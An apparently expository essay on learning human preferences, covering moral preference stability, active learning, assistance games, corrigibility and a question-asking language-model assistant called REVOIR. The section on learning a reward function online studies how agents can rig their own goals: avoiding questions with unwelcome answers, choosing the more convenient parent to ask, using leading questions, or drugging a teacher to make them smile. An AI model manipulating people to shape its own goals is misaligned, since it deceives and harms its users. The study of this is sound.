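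Moral questions can be hard even when the options are very different. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A system that keeps only the gap between two scores may put both near zero, although the first choice is agonising and the second doesn't matter. In the paper's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. A report of indecision shows that a case is close to the boundary between choosing one option and choosing the other, whereas a forced answer shows only which side it is on.

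### When chosen questions beat random ones

Active learning usually assumes that people's preferences stay the same throughout the questioning, that the system's family of models includes the way the person really judges, and that the answers contain little noise. Keswani and colleagues broke these assumptions one at a time in simulations of 50 people per setting, with 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 questions. They then checked how well the learned weights predicted each person's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

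| Simulated person | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no noise | Better with both methods |
| Drops all but the most important of 5 features after 10 questions | Bayesian method ahead again within 10 more questions |
| Does the same with 10 features, after 20 or 30 questions | Both methods similar or worse for the rest of the run |
| Switches to entirely new weights, 5 features | Bayesian method ahead within 20 more questions |
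| Switches to entirely new weights, 10 features | Both methods similar or worse |
| Uses if-then rules, many features | Bayesian method slightly better after 30 questions |
| Uses if-then rules, few features | Both methods similar or worse |
| Random noise in each answer | Bayesian method better, even with a lot of noise |
| Random noise in the weights | Both methods about the same at almost every noise level |

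A change of mind can do more harm when the system chooses its questions, because it chose the earlier ones to estimate the person's old weights. The answers to those questions stay in the data and influence which questions come next. A designer could discard the early answers or count them less, but would have to know that people's views were likely to change. Smaller changes did little damage, and both methods recovered well when the simulated person kept the four most important features and dropped the others.

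The two kinds of noise have different effects partly because the features multiply noise in the weights. The paper doesn't calculate how much this matters, but its settings allow a rough estimate. With five features that each range from 1 to 10, a noise level of 1 reverses about 6% of answers to random questions if it affects the answer, but more than 20% if it affects the weights. The simulations therefore don't show that noisy weights are worse than an equal amount of noise in the answers.

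### How a wrong model hides its mistakes

As an invented example, suppose the system always asks a person to choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient who has none but would gain more years of life. The system assumes that a dependent is worth some fixed number of years to that person, between 0 and 20, and tries to find that number.

In fact, the person chooses the patient with a dependent if the gap is under 6 years or over 15, and otherwise the patient who would gain more. When the gap is over 15 years, they assume that the other patient is much younger and can wait. Both methods start in the middle of the range and halve it with each answer.

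| Gap in years gained | Person chooses | System concludes that a dependent is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Patient who gains more | 0 to 10 years |
| 5 | Patient with a dependent | 5 to 10 years |
| 7.5 | Patient who gains more | 5 to 7.5 years |
| 6.25 | Patient who gains more | 5 to 6.25 years |
| 5.6 | Patient with a dependent | 5.6 to 6.25 years |

Every answer fits the model, so the system looks increasingly accurate. It now predicts with certainty that the person would favour the patient who gains more if the gap were 18 years, so it does not ask about gaps that large. This prediction is wrong, but further questions will all have gaps of about 6 years.

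Five random questions would have had a 71% chance of producing answers that no fixed value could explain, and ten a 94% chance. Such answers could show a designer that the model was wrong, though random questions wouldn't fix it, since no fixed value can predict more than 75% of this person's choices. This is a reason to include some random questions even when they don't improve accuracy. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, chosen and random questions also did about equally well when the model was badly wrong.

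Choosing which questions to ask can also make a harmless bias harmful. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers language models that answer in place of people. A judge's errors may balance out over an ordinary mix of questions but not over the mix that active learning selects. The learned values then shift away from those people's values.

Random questions also fail to reveal some moral views. For example, a person may want kidneys to go to rich and poor patients in proportion to their numbers. Who should get the next kidney then depends on who got the others, which a question about two patients leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that no set of separate pairwise answers can reveal the most strongly connected priorities of this kind, even to a learner who suspects they exist. To learn them, the system would have to ask about the whole allocation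 policy.

### People change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about who should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One study had 30 participants and a second had 82. On questions that divided people, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average. On three questions in the second study where nearly everybody agreed, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes were slips.

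*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published a year later, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 questions each. Six questions appeared twice in every session, and the average rate of changed answers ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the question. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores, calculated from that person's own estimated weights, were close together. The boundary method is designed to find these questions, so it tends to pick those that people are most likely to answer differently next time.

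The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and grouped participants by how stable their answers and models were. Both were relatively stable for 147 people and relatively unstable for 153. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had the reverse. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse than the individual models for all four groups.

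Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict both answers when someone answers the same question in two ways. A difference between two sessions' models also doesn't prove that the person's values changed, because noise alone would make models fitted to 60 answers differ. Keswani and colleagues report that the doubly unstable group's weights shifted more and more over the sessions, but their measure adds up squared changes, so it can only rise. Testing each session's model on later sessions gives better evidence of real change. In three of four such tests, the models' errors for the doubly unstable group increased with the number of questions since training, which unchanging noise wouldn't explain.

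It is still unclear which changes in people's answers a machine should follow. People with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers a better guide, or they may have got tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Their choices alone don't show which happened. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system needs people's reasons as well as their choices.

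### When asking changes the answer

Asking people for their reasons can change their answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that two interview participants, when asked why, changed their minds about whether dependents should count. Another participant had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began using it as a sign of the patient's future quality of life. The question set off these changes, though the participants may have been discovering what they thought.

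This is a danger if the machine benefits from particular answers. Suppose the designer of the surplus food assistant tells it to take the owner's answer as the truth and maximise the corresponding payoff. If owners are equally likely to be altruistic or selfish, a neutral question still gives an average payoff of 3. If a leading question gets every owner to claim to be altruistic, the assistant calculates a payoff of 4, which is what an altruist gets from donating. The assistant then donates everyone's food, and the owners actually get 1 on average, less than the 1.5 they would get if it stored the food without asking. An assistant that treated the answer as evidence would assign no value to the leading question, because both types of owner would answer it the same way.

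Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two conditions for avoiding such problems. A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the machine does can change, on average, the reward function it will end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the machine can discover but not alter. In symbols, where R is a reward function, h is everything the machine has done and observed, and μ is a possible state of the world,

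P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The machine's actions can change what it knows about μ but not which R belongs to each μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. They simulate this with an agent that moves around a small grid. Collecting money earns a reward of 10 if "banker" is right, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if "doctor" is right. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the father is nearer than the mother. They stipulate that the mother's answer is correct, and compare the agent with another whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

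| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Reward it expects | Real reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | Goes to hear the mother say it, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

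In the first two cases the process is riggable. As long as the agent doesn't ask, it counts "banker" and "doctor" as equally likely to be right, even though it knows what the answer would be. So it avoids asking when the answer would be unwelcome, and makes a pointless trip to ask when the answer would be welcome. In the third case the process is unriggable, because each parent is equally likely to give either answer. It is still influenceable, because the agent's choice of parent can decide which career counts as right. The agent asks the parent who is quicker to reach.

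The other agent illustrates a general remedy, defining the right goal as what the person would have said under a fixed default, whatever the machine actually does. The designers have to specify that default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable.

Meeting the conditions doesn't remove every reason to manipulate people. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the paper, a reader imagines a machine that is certain its goal is to make its teacher smile. The machine has no learning process to rig because it already knows its goal, but it could still drug the teacher to produce a smile.

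The remedy also works poorly with the interviews. If the default is what people would have said without being asked for reasons, the machine will ignore the views they reached after thinking, even if they consider those views better. If the machine uses the later views instead, it can again affect its own goal through the questions it asks.

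## A person who wants the machine to learn

The owner of a household assistant has a reason to teach it, because the assistant becomes more useful as it understands its owner better. By contrast, a driver who gets a nudge from a self-driving car gains nothing by showing how considerate they are, and may do better by pretending to be tougher. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the owner's situation into a formal model, the original assistance game.

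They started from two faults in the idea that a machine could infer a person's rewards through ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and then maximise them. First, a robot that watches somebody in the morning may learn that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to get some. Second, the method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach. A person who wanted the robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

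### The game and its solution

The game has a set of situations (states), a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the actions change the situation. The reward depends on the situation, both players' actions, and a hidden quantity θ, which here stands for whatever the machine doesn't know about the person's reward. Only the person learns θ at the start, but both players know how likely each value is. At every step both players act, see what the other did, and get the same reward. In the surplus food example, θ would be the owner's type, and both players would get whatever donating or storing the food is worth to that owner.

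Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard, because each must consider what the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because θ is the only thing the person knows that the machine doesn't. They use a proof with an imaginary coordinator that sees only what both players can see. The coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a rule, such as "put the food by the door if you are altruistic and in the fridge if you are selfish". After the person acts, the coordinator updates its belief about θ with Bayes' rule.

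The two-player game thus becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem in which a single planner can't see part of the situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible by considering only the current situation and the machine's belief about θ, without remembering how the machine came to hold that belief.

The problem is still hard, because the coordinator has to choose a rule that covers every possible θ. If there are ten possibilities and the person has five actions, there are 5¹⁰ rules to consider at each step, or nearly 10 million. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies that tried to solve assistance games allowed for about ten possible goals at most. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The solution also assumes that the person and the machine can agree on their rules beforehand,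 which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

### Asking without a bonus

Geary and colleagues had to add a bonus to their car's reward to make it explore. An assistance game needs no such bonus, because both players benefit from what the machine learns. In the surplus food example, the answer is worth 1.5 at even odds, so the assistant asks when the question costs less than that. The designer doesn't have to adjust a weight on information, but does have to state the cost of a question in the same units as the other payoffs.

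An assistant can learn to ask without being programmed to. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes two simulated players trained together, a "principal" who knew which objects to collect and an assistant who did not. The assistant learned to ask by moving into the principal's field of view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took a step closer only if the assistant should collect it. The assistant earned 0.5 on average and the principal −0.1, because the principal spent its effort answering instead of collecting. In another experiment, ten people scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone.

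An assistant that plans ahead can also choose when to ask. Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). A machine that finishes learning before it acts has to ask all its questions in advance, including those that turn out not to matter.

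Suppose there is only a 40% chance that the neighbours will be home to take the surplus food, and a question costs the owner 0.5. If the assistant asks now, the question is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it first finds out whether the neighbours are home, and asks only if they are, the question is worth 0.4 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.4. A machine that only compared asking now with never asking would ask too early. But the owner may be busy later, and if a question would then cost more than 1.25, the assistant should ask now.

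### Why an expert teaches badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show what a person gains by teaching a robot. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

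If θ is 0.51, a person who considers only their own two items will make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.02. The robot can conclude only that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It should act on the average, 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they get 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then takes the person to be nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which gives them both a reward of 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

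Making two paperclips gives a total reward of 92θ, and making one of each gives 51. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), which matches the paper's solution. An expert working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The example shows that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach, though here it is nearly as good. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise it to 69.28, so one well-chosen demonstration provides almost all of the possible gain.

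The experiment used a larger task, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid where some areas were more rewarding than others. The robot inferred the rewards from the route, then navigated by itself from a random starting point. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher balanced the route's reward against how well its features matched the mixture the robot would expect from somebody with the teacher's preferences. This took the teacher through more than one good area.

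Across 500 random sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstrations. It also learned best when it expected the person to be fairly consistent but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it could learn nothing from the route, and many different preferences would have led to the same route if it expected perfection. The scores covered only what the robot learned and did afterwards, not any reward the teacher gave up while demonstrating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will teach in this way, but the experiment had no human participants.

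People can also only teach what they know. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who is still finding out what they like, helped by a robot that sees only their choices. They found that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the robot's help. Someone whose choices clearly reflect what they have just experienced may do worse alone but give the robot more information about what they like.

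### Exploration rules that never ask

In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) object that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes both players know how the world works. In their simpler model, the machine has to learn about the world and the person at the same time. It can take one of several task actions, each leading to outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ and otherwise to outcome 0. The person values outcome 1 from that action at θ and outcome 0 at 1 − θ. The machine can also ask a question about each task action. Each question carries a penalty of 1, and the person answers "yes" with probability θ. The machine never sees its reward, so asking is the only way to find out what the person wants.

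*Thompson sampling*, a popular rule for balancing exploration with reward, fails here because it never asks. It chooses each action with the probability that this action is the best one. If the machine knew everything, it would have no reason to give up reward for an answer, so asking is not the best action in any world the machine considers possible. Without answers, every task action has an expected reward of 0.5, however much the machine learns about φ, so the machine chooses at random forever. Jeon and Van Roy point out that *upper confidence bound* methods, which favour the action with the highest plausible reward, fail for the same reason.

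A machine that asks at fixed intervals has the opposite problem, because it keeps asking after it no longer needs the answers. The remaining option is to explore first and then settle on whatever looks best. Jeon and Van Roy see this pattern in how companies train AI models on human feedback before releasing them. In a simulation with 16 task actions, exploring for 3,200 steps meant trying every task action and every question 100 times, so the questions alone carried a total penalty of 1,600. The machine still often failed to find the best action, and it couldn't correct the mistake later. The proof shows that the loss from settling on a worse action grows in proportion to time, but it doesn't show that the loss grows quickly, since after so many trials the machine's choice may be only slightly worse than the best one.

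*Information-directed sampling* chooses a mixture of actions that minimises

(expected loss compared with the best action)² ÷ information gained

In the surplus food example, suppose the decision comes up every day, and asking reduces the payoff by 1 and uses up the day. At even odds, an assistant that knew the owner's type would get 3 on average, so the expected loss is 1.5 for storing and 4 for asking. Asking reveals 1 bit about the owner's type, while storing reveals nothing. The formula's value is lowest when the assistant asks with 60% probability and otherwise stores, which it would do every day until it had asked. If storing were best for both types, the assistant would have no loss to reduce and would never ask.

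Jeon and Van Roy prove that the total loss under this rule grows more slowly than time: after T steps, it is at most about proportional to T^(3/4). In the simulated task, the loss can't exceed 2 per step anyway, and the proven limit is tighter than that only after about a billion steps. Averaged over ten random problems in the simulation, the total loss grew much more slowly than the proven limit, roughly as the square root of T.

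Like Geary and colleagues' bonus, the formula doesn't depend on how much time is left. In the food example, asking makes up for what it loses only if at least three days remain, including the day spent asking. With one day left, the assistant would still ask 60% of the time, even though it couldn't use the answer. The rule suits an assistant that will work with somebody for years, but not one that has a single decision to make.

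### When the person wants something new each time

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a person whose preference can change every round. The person knows the current preference and takes an action, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. Over time, the assistant therefore learns how to respond to each action, more than any lasting fact about the person.

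The person's actions work like buttons on a machine. If the assistant always responds to each button in the same way, the person can press the one whose response suits them best that day. The best set of responses depends on how often each preference comes up. The number of possible strategies for the pair grows extremely fast, reaching nearly a trillion with ten preferences, five buttons and ten responses.

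Their measure, *assistance regret*, compares what the pair earned with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Because finding the best pair can take too long, they compare the result with only 1 − 1/e of the best total, or about 63%. Over T rounds, the shortfall grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the upper bound on that average takes 16 times as many rounds.

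If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to the square root of T, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. The person can then announce a change of strategy by pressing a particular sequence of buttons, so the assistant doesn't have to discover the new strategy by trial and error.

The figure of 63% comes from a puzzle called maximum coverage. Suppose there are two buttons and six equally common preferences. One response satisfies preferences 1, 2 and 3, a second satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and a third satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The third satisfies the most by itself, but pairing it with either of the others satisfies only five preferences, while the first and second together satisfy all six. With many buttons and responses, guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is among the hardest problems of its kind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use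 this to prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every assistance game, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists think are hard (that is, unless RP = NP).

Both results concern the worst case, and many real games may be easier. But getting 63% of the best total isn't necessarily an improvement, since a person who could get 70% alone might do worse with the assistant. The proof also requires a lot of the person, who has to run an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes strategy, while the assistant adapts to them.

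The guarantee holds however the preferences vary, as long as they don't respond to what the players do. If they can respond, and the person has only two buttons for three or more preferences, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some games every algorithm scores at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best strategies in hindsight. Their proof assumes the preferences change in whatever way hurts the players most, which is harsher than anything an assistant's questions are likely to cause. Still, the guarantee doesn't cover people whose wishes change because of how the assistant treats them.

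### Reading an action as a hint

The other study from July 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), looks for games that are easy to solve. In its example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth, and each can go on top or at the side. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

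A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone. Somebody who wants the wide shape must then put their block at the side. Somebody who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so they put it at the side half the time. If the robot thinks at first that the probability of the wide shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.2, the probability rises only to 1/3, so the robot completes the tall shape. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape as well. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing the person does will get them the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot *incorrigible*, meaning that the person can't redirect it. (The off-switch game is about another kind of corrigibility, whether a machine will let people switch it off.)

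Their method, *Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response*, takes the reasoning one step further:

1. It works out how the robot just described would respond to each move, assuming that it usually but not always picks the better response.
2. It works out which move a person who expected those responses would make for each goal.
3. The real robot interprets the person's move as coming from such a person.

For b = 0.2 and a moderately consistent robot, the second step gives these expected rewards.

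| Person's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape does better by putting the block on top, because this removes the robot's doubt. Only someone who wants the wide shape will put the block at the side, so the real robot treats a block there as a request for the wide shape and completes that shape. The team gets the full 2 points whichever shape the person wants.

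Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible solution if two conditions hold. Each goal must lead to different moves, and the person must lose nothing by making the move that identifies their goal. The time needed to check these conditions and find the solution grows only in proportion to the product of the number of goals and each player's number of actions. The office supplies example fails the second condition because the person has to give up 0.02 to make their preference clear.

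All the results come from calculations on the block example, with no human participants, so they don't show whether people give such hints. A person who wants the tall shape but doesn't think about the robot will put the block at the side half the time, and the new robot will then build the wrong shape. With b = 0.2, the new robot's average reward is 2 with people who give hints and 1.2 with people who don't, while the ordinary robot gets 1.6 with either. (These averages are not in the paper.) The new robot is better only if more than half of people give hints. If only 5% of people wanted the wide shape, that share would have to be about 90%.

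Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have questioned such robots for depending more on assumptions about people, but reply that the robots respond more to what people do and so give people more control. This is a good argument for a robot that somebody uses every day, since a person who gets the wrong shape once can learn what a block at the side means. It is less convincing for someone using the robot for the first time.

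### Whether to adopt a selfish person's weights

None of these models requires the person to be selfish, since the reward can give any weight to other people's welfare. A robot can fetch coffee without wanting any itself, but an assistant that maximises its owner's reward has to give the neighbours exactly as much weight as the owner does. Asking the owner can therefore help or harm the neighbours, depending on what the assistant would have done otherwise.

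| Probability that the owner is altruistic | Without asking: owner | Without asking: neighbours | After asking: owner | After asking: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 10 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 | 3.8 | 9.0 |

If the owner is equally likely to be altruistic or selfish, the assistant would store the food without asking, so the question benefits everybody on average. If the owner is 75% likely to be altruistic, the assistant would donate the food without asking. The owner then gains 1 point from the question and the neighbours lose 2.5, because the assistant finds out which owners are selfish and stops donating their food. The assistance game counts only the owner's gain.

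There is a reasonable case for accepting this. The food belongs to the owner, and the neighbours have no claim to it. Owners would also soon stop using an assistant that gave away their dinner. The case is weaker when the owner's choice harms other people rather than just failing to help them.

Russell proposes setting negative altruism to zero while leaving indifference alone, but spite and indifference can do the same harm. Suppose two owners both want their assistant to leave rotting food by the neighbours' fence instead of in the bin, which does the neighbours 4 units of harm. The first finds the fence less convenient (r = −1) but enjoys annoying the neighbours (λ = −0.5), so the strength of the preference is −1 + (−0.5) × (−4) = 1. The second finds the fence more convenient (r = 1) and doesn't care about the neighbours (λ = 0), so the strength is also 1. If the assistant sets negative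 altruism to zero, it will refuse the first owner and obey the second, although the harm to the neighbours would be the same. The assistant also can't tell the owners apart by watching this choice, because the choice depends on both private taste and concern for others, as it did with the cook's onion.

Somebody who minds having less than others may resent their success or think the division is unfair. If a machine treats both as envy and ignores them, it will also ignore legitimate complaints.

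Changing the owner's weights also removes the incentive that makes an assistance game work, which is that the assistant will use what the owner teaches it in the owner's favour. A spiteful owner who knows that the assistant ignores spite has a reason to claim that the fence is simply closer. A selfish owner has a similar reason to mislead an assistant that gives the neighbours' payoff half the weight of the owner's. That assistant values donating the food at −2 + 0.5 × 10 = 3 and storing it at 2, so it donates. If the owner claims that their payoff from donating is −4 instead of −2, the value of donating falls to 1 and the assistant keeps the food in the fridge.

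In economics, *mechanism design* studies how to give people an incentive to be honest in such cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their model, in which the robot serves several people whose aims may conflict, but they don't develop it.

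## A language-model assistant that weighs a question against acting

In an assistance game, the machine starts with a list of everything the person might want. An assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, such as "save the food", has no such list, so it has to come up with the possible meanings before it can decide whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) to do both. It consists of prompts to an existing language model and some arithmetic on the replies, so it needs no training of its own.

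### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR first has the language model write down several things the user might mean, five in the main tests. The model then scores each meaning from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR divides each score by the total to get weights that add up to 1. REVOIR uses these weights as probabilities, but because they measure only fit, a rare meaning can get as much weight as a common one that fits equally well.

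To estimate the value of acting, the model drafts an answer, scores it against each meaning, and takes the weighted average of the scores, minus a penalty for any burden on the user. To estimate the value of asking, it writes five candidate questions. For each question and each meaning, it writes the reply a user with that meaning in mind would give, updates the weights, and drafts and scores a new answer. The value of a question is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for the effort of reading and answering it. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than that of acting, and otherwise acts. After each reply, it repeats the process.

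The same model usually does all of these jobs. If its list of possible meanings leaves out what the user meant, none of the simulated users will have that meaning either, and REVOIR may not ask. But it writes a new list after each reply, which gives it another chance to include the right meaning. These steps also take computing time. With a small model, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens (pieces of text) per conversation at its lowest setting, compared with 2,600 for an ordinary agent that reasons briefly before each step.

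### An example with two films

One of the test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. Suppose the model gives the 1947 film a score of 8 and the remake a score of 2, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a question costs the user 0.1, including the reply. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

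If the assistant's answer ends the conversation, naming Gwenn is worth 0.8. Asking which film the user means always leads to the right answer but carries a penalty of 0.1, so it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the assistant asks. It would answer without asking if the penalty were more than 0.2.

Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, also at a cost of 0.1.

| Assistant's choice | Answer is final | User can correct it |
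|---|---|---|
| Answer "Edmund Gwenn" | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.98 |
| Ask which film | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The question is no longer worth asking, because every user has to answer it but only the 20% whom the assistant misreads need a correction. Asking would be better only if the penalty for a correction were above 0.5, five times the penalty for a question.

This depends on users noticing the mistake. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, which here assumes that everyone who meant the remake will object. Somebody who doesn't know who was in either film may accept "Edmund Gwenn" and leave with the wrong name. If only half of the users who meant the remake correct the answer, answering first is worth 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.89, and asking is again slightly better. An answer that mentions the year of the film would make the mistake easier to spot.

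The example also shows why a machine scored on information gain asks more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that replaces the score of the answer with the certainty of the belief, measured as 1 minus the ratio of the belief's entropy to the highest possible entropy. When the answer is final and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, asking raises certainty from 0.28 to 1, so this version would ask even with a penalty for asking of up to 0.72, compared with 0.2 for REVOIR. At weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the limits are 0.29 for this version and 0.05 for REVOIR.

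### Tests on ambiguous questions

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings. The researchers tested the methods on 200 of these questions, which had 380 meanings in total. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, played the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant and no corrections allowed, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than the ordinary reasoning agents. The information-gain version and a version that asked until its belief was concentrated enough were about as accurate as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR was the most accurate method and needed fewer questions and corrections than those two versions.

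The paper gives full figures for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers varied how many words the user could read and write without penalty, from 100 read and 50 written to 400 read and 200 written. Beyond that allowance, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the allowance. In the table, "contacts" are questions plus corrections.

| Method | Final answer: questions | Final answer: score | Correctable: contacts | Correctable: score |
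|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest allowance | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest allowance | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest allowance | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest allowance | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Agent that sees the true answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

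REVOIR's main advantage here is that it bothers the user less. Its scores are close to those of the ordinary agent. REVOIR and the information-gain version ask about equally often when the answer is final and the allowance is small. But when the penalty on words is low, the information-gain version keeps asking without improving its answers much.

REVOIR asked fewer questions at every allowance when the user could correct it. It also needed fewer contacts in total at six of the seven allowances. At the smallest one, the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2 because the corrections outnumbered the questions they replaced. This is an exception to the claim by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that REVOIR, unlike the other methods, needed fewer contacts in total.

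To combine accuracy and effort, the researchers subtract κ times the number of contacts from the score, so κ (α in the paper) is the loss of accuracy that a user would accept to avoid one contact. REVOIR beats the other methods they compare when κ is above 0.008 for final answers, or 0.002 for answers the user can correct. But these values of κ are low. With final answers, the published figures imply that a direct answer beats every listed version of REVOIR once κ is above about 0.022, so the best policy in this test for users who dislike questions more than this is never to ask. That threshold is less than a fifth of the gap in accuracy between a direct answer and one by an agent that sees the true answer.

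### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the ordinary agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers infer that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask. The small gains in accuracy don't suggest that longer reasoning made the model better at guessing what the user meant, which would have been a good reason to ask less.

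REVOIR and the other interactive methods did worse than direct answering in one case, when Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning. Its direct answers were long and covered several possible meanings of the question. Asked about Santa, it listed four productions with their actors. The scoring doesn't penalise length or unneeded material as long as the answer stays on topic, so the test favours this approach. Covering several meanings is still sensible when the answer is short, because a user can read two names faster than a question about which film they meant. It works less well for actions, since an assistant can't both freeze the food and give it away.

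### How realistic the simulated users were

Nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them if they had asked the question. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations (81%). However, people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and the simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people would have rejected. These errors matter more than the overall agreement suggests, because the value of acting first depends on users correcting the right mistakes. The nine people were also given the intended meaning in writing, while someone asking their own question may be less clear about what they meant.

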